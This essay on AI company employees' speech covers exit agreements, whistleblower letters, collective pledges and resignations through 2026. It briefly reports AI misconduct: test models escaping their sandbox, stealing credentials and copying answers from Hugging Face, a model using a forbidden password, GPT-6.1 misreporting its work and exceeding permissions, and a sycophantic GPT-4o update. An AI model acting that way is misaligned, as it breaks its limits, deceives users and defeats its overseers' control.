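Vox revealed the agreements on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published corporate documents from April 2023, which Altman had signed, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity.

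Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so Altman's signature doesn't settle what he knew. In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about his knowledge and involvement. Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, by then and made the declaration in support of a lawsuit against OpenAI.

On 22 May Altman and two other executives answered questions about the contracts at the weekly staff meeting (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024)). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms, according to NBC Los Angeles, and removed them from its standard exit papers. The release didn't cover people whom OpenAI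 had also agreed not to criticise (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)).

OpenAI gave way in six days, even faster than Google did over its lifelong ban on criticism in 2026. Neither company had to delay a product. Current OpenAI employees also had a direct interest in the outcome, since nearly all of them would eventually leave and want to keep their shares. By contrast, an engineer who asks to halt a release usually has to persuade colleagues whose shares might lose value if the company agrees.

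### What the agreements did to other people's silence

A secret agreement not to criticise a company misleads people who never signed it. If Ruth knew of twenty former colleagues who had never criticised OpenAI, she might reasonably conclude that they had no serious complaints, when the agreement may have kept them silent. This is a form of pluralistic ignorance created by contract.

The LessWrong post suggested that former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI say so publicly, which would make the silence of the rest more informative. The idea came from companies that regularly state they have received no secret government order for customer data, and delete the statement if they receive one. But by the time of the post, only five people had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from their promise not to criticise it. One former employee explained in the comments that the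 email releasing him still seemed to forbid him to say that the promise had existed, so he had to ask OpenAI's human resources department for permission.

Kelsey Piper, the journalist who broke the story for Vox, was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. Around half a dozen former employees she already knew had told her they had been released, and she saw no reason the company would have singled them out. She thought most people simply did not want to make a public statement.

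The contracts may have silenced fewer people than their wording suggests. Beth Barnes, who went on to lead research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had signed one. She wrote that the possible financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and that it had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take her shares. She did feel unable to share criticism beyond a small circle, but for reasons that remained after OpenAI's retreat: ordinary confidentiality agreements, a wish to be seen as a neutral expert, and companies' informal power, such as the ability to make life harder for a critic's friends who still work there.

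Her account is only one person's. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2024, told TIME he had signed an exit agreement to keep the right to sell his shares. He spoke publicly anyway, although he feared he might never get access to equity worth millions.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name.

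The letter argues that AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how good their safeguards are, but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Confidentiality agreements stop those employees from speaking to anyone except the company that may be ignoring the problem.

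Whistleblower laws didn't solve this, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts. A bank employee who reports fraud can get legal protection and sometimes a share of the fine. If Ruth reported her seven bad runs, she might be describing a serious danger but not a crime. Legislators later proposed laws to cover such reports.

The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
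2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The last request went furthest, but it came with a concession. Once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use that first.

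Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on colleagues trusting one another to keep confidences, and he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". His worry is reasonable, because a team that expects leaks may write less down and show its test results to fewer people, which would make dangers harder to notice. But it applies mainly to the letter's fourth request, since a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing anything confidential.

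Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group offered few details. Confidentiality agreements would explain some of that, but they also left outsiders with little to check. Kokotajlo gave one example to the New York Times, in the article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished. He had been told that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Some OpenAI staff believed that this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft replied that the tests hadn't used any OpenAI model.

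### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It added that it already had an anonymous hotline, which it had introduced in April, two months before the letter. That summer, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman, worried that the agreements were stopping staff from going to regulators (Grassley (2024)).

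In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. In the three-page document, OpenAI (2024) told staff they should feel free to raise concerns "without fear of reprisal". A much longer version followed in January 2026. Judged against the Right to Warn letter's four requests, it gives staff more freedom to raise concerns inside the company and with governments than with the public.

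| Request in the letter | OpenAI's position in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| No ban on criticism, no threat to vested equity | Gone from standard exit papers since 2024, except for mutual agreements |
| Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous hotline run by OpenAI's compliance team; staff may also go directly to public authorities; no independent body |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public | No general promise; the policy notes that EU law sometimes protects public disclosure |
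| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | Unauthorised disclosure, including leaks to the media, counts as misconduct |

OpenAI's (2026) policy covers any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm, even if nobody has broken a rule. With help from experts, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, but it doesn't formally investigate the concern. It can pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. This would help Ruth if the committee deciding on the launch had seen only the old report with a zero in it, but much less if it had read about her seven bad runs and decided to launch anyway.

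AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier AI company and found that it fully or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI also pointed out that the policy offers no appeal and doesn't make clear whether employees could enforce its promises in court. At that point, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no policy. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, while improving their own rules, had lobbied against laws that contained whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

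### When 97% of the staff signed

Seven months earlier, far more OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Altman. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman but signed the letter after staff pressed him to change sides.

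About 500 people had signed the letter at the outset, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon (Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023)). Senior colleagues were posting the same sentence online, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". By then, an employee with doubts could see that nearly everyone else had signed, and anyone who read the list could work out who hadn't. That December, Business Insider reported that some employees had felt pressured by colleagues to sign, and that many had no real wish to work for Microsoft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, says he refused to sign. OpenAI dismissed him the following spring for what it called a leak.

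Employees also had a financial reason to sign. They were waiting for a tender offer that would value OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put it in doubt. It went ahead in February 2024, after his return. Each signature also strengthened the financial case for signing, because if 500 colleagues really left for Microsoft, OpenAI shares would be worth little, even to someone who had supported the board. An employee could therefore have signed for purely financial reasons, without being influenced by colleagues' opinions.

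Staff may also have had innocent reasons to oppose Altman's firing. The board never told them what he had done wrong, so they had little reason to accept a decision that might destroy the company. After Altman returned, one employee told Semafor that leaders had repeatedly said the dispute was not about AI safety, without saying what it was about. Many staff probably also liked Altman, believed in the company's mission and wanted to keep working together.

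This explanation probably accounts for a large share of the signatures. In Asch's experiments, unanimous groups swayed only about a third of answers, so it would be surprising if pressure alone had led 97% of employees to sign. But an employee who privately agreed with the board would have looked much like everyone else, and nobody held the anonymous vote that would have been needed to count such employees.

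The two letters suggest that visible colleagues can make speaking up easier or harder, depending on what they are asking for. People who signed in November were protecting their shares and joining a majority, while those who signed in June feared for their shares or their jobs and had few others signing with them. The number of signatures on a letter is therefore weak evidence of how many people agree with it, unless one also knows what people stood to lose by signing.

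### Equity and speech in 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, nearly six times its valuation in early 2024. If Kokotajlo's $1.7 million stake had risen in line with that, it would have been worth almost $10 million, though new shares issued in the meantime would reduce the figure.

Such sales can also make people more independent by giving them savings, which developers told Widder and colleagues made it easier to object. Someone whose wealth is still in shares they can't sell is in a weaker position. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026, after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares that he couldn't sell until the company had listed on the stock market and a further waiting period had passed. He said in *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) that the shares made up a huge part of his net worth.

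Ho nevertheless posted online that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell if they could. OpenAI's old exit agreements would have made such a post very risky. But he was criticising the company's valuation, which required no confidential evidence. He suspected that most of his former colleagues avoided thinking too hard about such questions.

A stock market listing would weaken one of the threats in the old exit papers, exclusion from tender offers, because former employees could then sell their shares to anyone. But staff would still own shares that could fall on news of a halt, and leaders would have far more at stake than engineers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $20 billion (*Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*). A 1% fall would cost him more than $200 million. That doesn't show that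 money decides what he thinks about safety, but owning shares can give people a financial incentive to avoid a halt even if no contract mentions criticism.

Like Google, Anthropic has moved away from banning criticism. In July 2024, a co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said the company was removing them and wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

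Confidentiality agreements remain the main legal restriction. OpenAI (2026) says its agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects, and cites national security as a reason. If Ruth worked there and resigned today, she could probably tell a journalist that she thought the launch was reckless, but she could still be sued for showing the journalist the logs of her seven bad runs.

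## The Pacing the Frontier letter and the public resignations of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies published a letter about preparing to slow AI development. Most gave their names, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported them. Two years earlier, only thirteen people had signed the Right to Warn letter, nearly half of them anonymously. The 2026 signatories asked for little, but their letter let anyone worried about the speed of AI development see how many colleagues and competitors shared the worry.

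### The break-in at Hugging Face

A week earlier, OpenAI (2026) had disclosed that its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had left off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. The test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could only install software through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get online. They then identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers, and used stolen credentials and further flaws to copy the answers from its database.

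Ruth's model did something similar on a tiny scale when it used a password it had been told not to touch. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

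### What the signatories asked for

Before the letter came out, employees circulated it inside OpenAI and Anthropic and shared it with staff at Google DeepMind, according to Business Report's *AI’s race to the future faces a new question*. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a few sentences long. It starts from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. The letter says society may need to buy time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together.

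The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of a pause, with someone outside the companies to check that everyone kept to it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

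Benton (2026) pointed out in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that companies could face antitrust claims if they agreed among themselves to hold back. This was a legal reason to involve a government.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list from the first day, which has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later put the total at 1,324.

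In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi quoted Andrew Trask's count from the evening of the release. Trask took the number of staff from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn relies on people to update their profiles, and the totals include recruiters and sales staff as well as engineers. The Google figure seems to compare signatories from the whole company with a headcount closer to DeepMind's alone, so DeepMind's real share was probably lower. The combined share was about 4%, though thezvi thought it was much higher among the biggest names.

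The request was mild enough that people who had disagreed about the Right to Warn letter both signed this one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had said the earlier letter damaged trust between colleagues, while Neel Nanda had signed it by name. This time, signers didn't have to reveal anything confidential or accuse an employer. Achiam said he hoped the new tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

### Why it matters that everyone can see the list

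John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, similarly thought coordination would become possible once people at companies in China and the United States saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

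The worry predated the letter. In a 2022 survey that anyone in the field could have read, the typical respondent, a machine learning researcher, gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. But suppose Ruth and Maya work for rival companies, and each would support a slowdown if the other's company joined in. Ruth has read the survey and knows that Maya is probably worried, but she doesn't know whether Maya realises that people at Ruth's company are worried too. If Maya expects Ruth's company to race ahead, she will want her own to do the same. If Ruth guesses this, she has no reason to argue for restraint. A public list removes this particular doubt if both have read it and each knows the other has.

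Whether that helps depends on what the companies want. Axios described their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do. If so, common knowledge changes nothing, because a company that knows its rivals would like to slow down still gains by overtaking them, and only penalties would stop it. Schulman's reason for signing makes more sense if each company would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, which game theorists call an assurance game. Companies would then need confidence that the others will slow down and a way to check that they have, and a public letter can provide some of that confidence.

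Employees may have different incentives from their employers. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote beside his signature that "we can't do this unless everyone does", which fits an assurance game, where each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. But Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might well prefer the company that kept going.

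The letter also showed agreement on only a narrow point. Akrolsmir's copy includes 70 comments from signatories, who disagree about a good deal. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, didn't want the United States to slow down while its competitors advanced. All of them could honestly support building the tools, but they might disagree about using them.

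### How one cautious person can stop nine others

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how people influence one another when they have different thresholds, meaning the number of others who must act before they will. Suppose ten engineers are deciding whether to refuse to work on a release, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The engineer with a threshold of 0 refuses whatever the others do. That refusal is enough for the engineer with a threshold of 1, their two refusals are enough for the engineer with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have refused.

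If the engineer with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first engineer would still refuse, but nobody would join after a single refusal, so the other nine would carry on working. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but refusals would fall from ten to one. An outsider would probably conclude that the first team had serious doubts about the release and the second had one unusual member, although nine of the ten people are the same.

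The second team is also much closer to a mass refusal than it looks. If any one of the nine refused for a private reason, there would be two refusals. Both engineers with a threshold of 2 would then join, and the rest would follow. Milgram's results look a little like this, since one person's refusal led few participants to refuse, but a second led many to. A manager could stop the chain just as easily by keeping the first refusal quiet.

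Real colleagues don't have equal influence. It might take six junior engineers to persuade Ruth, but only one chief scientist. Nobody seems to have measured thresholds inside an AI company, so the model is more useful for explaining why similar teams might behave very differently than for predicting what a particular team will do.

With a conditional pledge, no engineer has to refuse first. Suppose each of the ten engineers promises, in confidence, to refuse only if all ten make the same promise. Anyone who signs then knows they will refuse only alongside nine others. That is enough even for the engineer with a threshold of 9, so all ten can sign and all ten refuse.

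The pledge could also take effect at a lower number. If it needed only three signatures, the engineers with thresholds of 0, 2 and 2 would sign, and the other seven would follow once their refusal was public. If it needed two, it would fail, because only the engineer with a threshold of 0 is willing to refuse with a single companion. Organisers who don't know people's thresholds have to choose between a high number, which reassures cautious people but lets a few holdouts block the pledge, and a low number, which is easier to reach but may deter most of the people the pledge needs.

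### A pledge for AI researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in 2026, applies the idea to the whole industry. Researchers would pledge to pause work on making AI more capable for some number of months if enough employees at every frontier AI company pledged the same. They could take leave, walk out, or stay at work and do only safety research. Organisers would verify each person's name and employer but keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. Meanwhile, they would publish a running total for each company, identifying the companies only as "Org. A" and so on.

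The model for this was a moratorium in biology. Researchers gave up work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. The AI version is still a proposal. Its first step is a survey of researchers, and both numbers remain undecided.

The pledge would be hard to enforce. Once it took effect, each signatory might prefer to let the others walk out, and a court is unlikely to order anyone to stop work. Publishing the names would put signatories' reputations at stake, but people also need to be able to withdraw, for instance if they change jobs. Many might withdraw as the total approached the target and they began to expect that they would have to act. Managers could also see the running totals, which would give them time to offer bonuses or threaten dismissals.

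One possible remedy is to pay people who sign if too few others join, an idea the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed in 1998 for funding public goods. Signing then becomes attractive even to people who expect the pledge to fail, but unfortunately it is just as attractive to those among them who would never walk out.

Requiring all seven companies to take part, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, makes failure more likely. If each had a 70% chance of reaching its target, and the chances were independent, all seven would do so only about 8% of the time. Success at one company would encourage the others, so the odds might be better. But thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the July letter, which asked far less of people. Chinese researchers who walked out could face consequences beyond losing their jobs, and those on H-1B visas in the United States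 would have 60 days to find a new employer.

Excluding the least willing companies would make the target easier to reach but leave those companies free to catch up. One reader of the proposal estimated that developers he considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leaders, so if only the leading companies stopped for a year, those developers would overtake them.

Companies might also manage without the people who left. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios. Someone still has to decide what the code should do, and according to the proposal, the consensus among researchers is that a walkout would slow things down, though that may not last. *What if AI safety employees unionised* includes a warning that if AI could improve itself within nine months, researchers have little time left for a refusal to matter.

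Organisers would also have to guard against infiltration. They would need to confirm that each person works at an AI company without alerting the employer, and the proposal concedes that checking a work email address always carries some risk. A company could also ask loyal employees to sign with no intention of leaving. Their false promises might push the total over the target, and the organisers would then publish everyone's names just before a walkout too small to work. Stricter checks would keep out more impostors but require honest signatories to hand over more identifying evidence.

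A union could solve some of these problems. Members vote on a strike before anyone stops work, which makes the ballot a kind of conditional pledge, and the union can pay them from a strike fund. *What if AI safety employees unionised* adds that union contracts can protect visas and let shares keep vesting during a strike. But unions mostly bargain with one employer at a time, so a strike at Google DeepMind would not reassure its staff about what Anthropic or DeepSeek would do.

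### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees with him

Jacob Coxon signed the letter in July and resigned from Anthropic in September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on how to train models. In a post on X he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

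Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners, though he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was not objecting to a particular release. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his first shares, which would have vested after six. The company was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had put shares he already owned at risk. Coxon still had a financial stake in the industry through his equity in OpenAI.

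Coxon also claimed that the people building AI, including his former colleagues, earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied in public that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

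Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also backed Coxon. Speaking only for himself, he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. If he is right, a junior engineer who takes senior colleagues' calm as a sign that all is well is making the mistake called pluralistic ignorance.

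Hubinger's reply probably did more to correct that mistake than a second resignation would have. Colleagues could see that a senior person shared Coxon's fears and was willing to say so under his own name while still working there. The reply may also have weakened Coxon's appeal to other researchers to demand different conditions, because it suggested that someone could share those fears and stay.

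They seem to differ mainly over what happens when a careful person leaves. Benton, whom Hubinger had managed on Anthropic's safety team, describes colleagues who feel trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue. The risk of a careless replacement is a better reason to stay for a safety researcher than for someone in Coxon's job, because a careless safety researcher could make the next model more dangerous, while Coxon's replacement would mostly do what he had been doing. In either case, one departure hardly slows a company down, and its main effect comes from what other people learn from it.

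Benton left Anthropic to join METR about two weeks before he published his account on 11 September. He had meant to write about his reasons at some point, and says Coxon's resignation made him want to say more straight away. This is a rare first-hand report of one colleague's action prompting another to speak sooner, though Coxon did not influence Benton's decision to leave.

The resignations began before the letter. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who ran safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril", though he didn't say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Coxon's appeal doesn't seem to have set off a chain like the one in Granovetter's first team. People presumably have a separate threshold for each kind of action. More than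 a thousand were ready to sign alongside their bosses, but far fewer would contradict their company's public image, and fewer still would give up their jobs.

### How much a signature was worth

One objection to the letter is that signing it carried little risk. Amodei had signed, two companies had endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive rather than joining colleagues in dissent.

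A signature is weaker evidence of what someone thinks when signing requires little sacrifice. Suppose half of Anthropic's staff privately want AI development to slow down, and that 15% of them sign, along with 5% of the rest. About 10% of all staff would then sign, which matches the actual share, and a signature would raise the chance that a given person wants a slowdown from 50% to 75%. Coxon's resignation is much stronger evidence of Coxon's views, because few people who were relaxed about AI would give up shares to say the opposite.

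The signatures don't look like the result of heavy pressure. About 90% of Anthropic's staff didn't sign, even though the chief executive had, whereas 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter that brought Altman back. Nearly a quarter of the July signatories withheld their names, perhaps because some thought signing was risky. The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic and lowest at Google, which had not endorsed the letter. That could reflect the influence of leaders, but Anthropic also tends to attract people who worry about AI, and its staff were circulating the letter before Google DeepMind's staff had seen much of it. Signing did not protect people in later disputes, and OpenAI dismissed one signatory, Jasmine Wang, that autumn.

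It also helped that signing the letter required little sacrifice. If the aim was to let people at rival companies see that they agreed with each other, a thousand easy signatures may have done more than five from people who had to give something up to sign. But the signatures couldn't show how many signers would still support a slowdown if it delayed their own product.

A more serious objection is that the letter halted nothing. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* argued that the signatories must have known it was futile to ask a government hostile to international cooperation for help, and that they should have asked before the companies invested billions in the race. On 28 August, exactly a month after the letter came out, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,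 who had signed the letter, was still writing that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

OpenAI paused some training that summer, and Nolan linked the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to growing concern among staff. But Altman attributed OpenAI's pause to the break-in, and he was already talking about it within a day or so of the letter's release, so the break-in is the likelier cause.

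The signatories had asked for tools, and building a reliable way to verify a slowdown would take years of technical and diplomatic work, so a few months without a halt is not much evidence that they failed. But without a halt, their letter is not an example of colleagues stopping a release.

An earlier letter had demanded an actual halt. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on all developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major company paused. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then MIT students, asked the first hundred signatories why they had signed. Relatively few of those who answered thought AI was about to threaten humanity's survival, and many hadn't expected a pause. They were more often worried about how fast companies were competing, and wanted to start a public debate or encourage regulation.

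Comments on the 2026 letter show a similar mixture of motives. Some signatories feared for humanity's survival, some wanted binding regulation, and others thought a plan made in advance would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that slowing AI down could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted somebody to study a slowdown first. The signatories who commented probably have the strongest views, so the motives of the other thousand are even less certain.

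The two groups differed more in where they worked. Many of the 2023 signatories were academics with no large model to pause, while nearly all the 2026 signatories worked for companies that could have stopped development. An Anthropic engineer thinking of refusing to work on a release could learn from the July list that more than 500 colleagues wanted a way to slow AI down, but not whether any of them would refuse with her.

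## A model OpenAI held back, and the staff dispute over unreleased models

On 28 September 2026, two months after the July letter, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model had fallen short in safety tests. The official reasons are public, but the staff's discussions before the decision are not.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

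The Wall Street Journal broke the news, reporting that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Its article also appeared in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from one newspaper and one official, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

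Jain told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, because it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ruth's seven bad runs were a scope authorisation problem.

GPT-6.1 was an improvement in other ways. It wrote better, finished more long tasks without help and was less "lazy", OpenAI's word for a model that gives up or takes shortcuts on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that keeps going is more useful but also more likely to exceed its permissions. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar".

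The halt came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often launched products, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI did not lose all its work on the model, because it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks later.

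### Did a rule decide it, or did people?

The Journal didn't say which two evaluations the model had failed, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* pointed out. They may be among those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the previous model's tests and risks. OpenAI had tested whether that model respected warnings, and whether it deceived users about its code or when its search tool was broken. But the public doesn't know GPT-6.1's scores, the passing scores, or whether OpenAI set the passing scores before it saw the results.

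It is also unclear who made the decision. In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 as an example of a model it held back to meet its safety standards. It said that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions and that the board's safety committee may oversee them, which does not establish whether either did so for GPT-6.1.

Jain's mention of a bar suggests that a standard already existed. The Journal's mention of concerned researchers suggests that people had to speak up, and the trade-off with laziness suggests that somebody had to weigh one result against another. All of this could be true, because the people who run a test are usually the ones who report that a model has failed it. If there was a fixed pass mark, a junior tester could have stopped the launch by submitting a score. Otherwise, someone had to persuade an executive, and the number of colleagues who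 agreed may have mattered a great deal. The case shows that OpenAI was willing to halt a release, but it is very weak evidence about whether staff objections caused the halt.

OpenAI also had reasons to be careful that month that had little to do with its staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that the company apologised for hacking Australian government websites on the day of the announcement, and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. Without these pressures, OpenAI might have launched the model despite the same test results.

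Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed work on an earlier Astra model until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. The requirement applied because OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the framework's "critical" level of hacking ability, even though it hadn't shown that the model had. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, missing data counted against Thiokol's engineers.

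### Launches with less time to test

In accounts of earlier launches, staff had much less power to delay them. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. One person told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

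In its account for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release. This is consistent with the Post's account, because testers can spend months on early versions while the company's own staff have a week for the final checks. Ruth's team had also tested its model at length, and the problem appeared only in the final version.

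The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside groups now had days to test OpenAI's newest models for serious risks, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can do in a day what used to take people weeks, but it helps less with a danger nobody has thought of yet, because someone has to notice the danger before they can write a test for it.

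Later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off". The testers had only an impression to offer, while the measured results and trial users' reactions looked good. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits* quotes the company's later admission that releasing it was "the wrong call". OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely. The decision on GPT-6.1 is at least consistent with that promise.

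### Models that only employees can use

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were increasingly worried about the companies' unreleased models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

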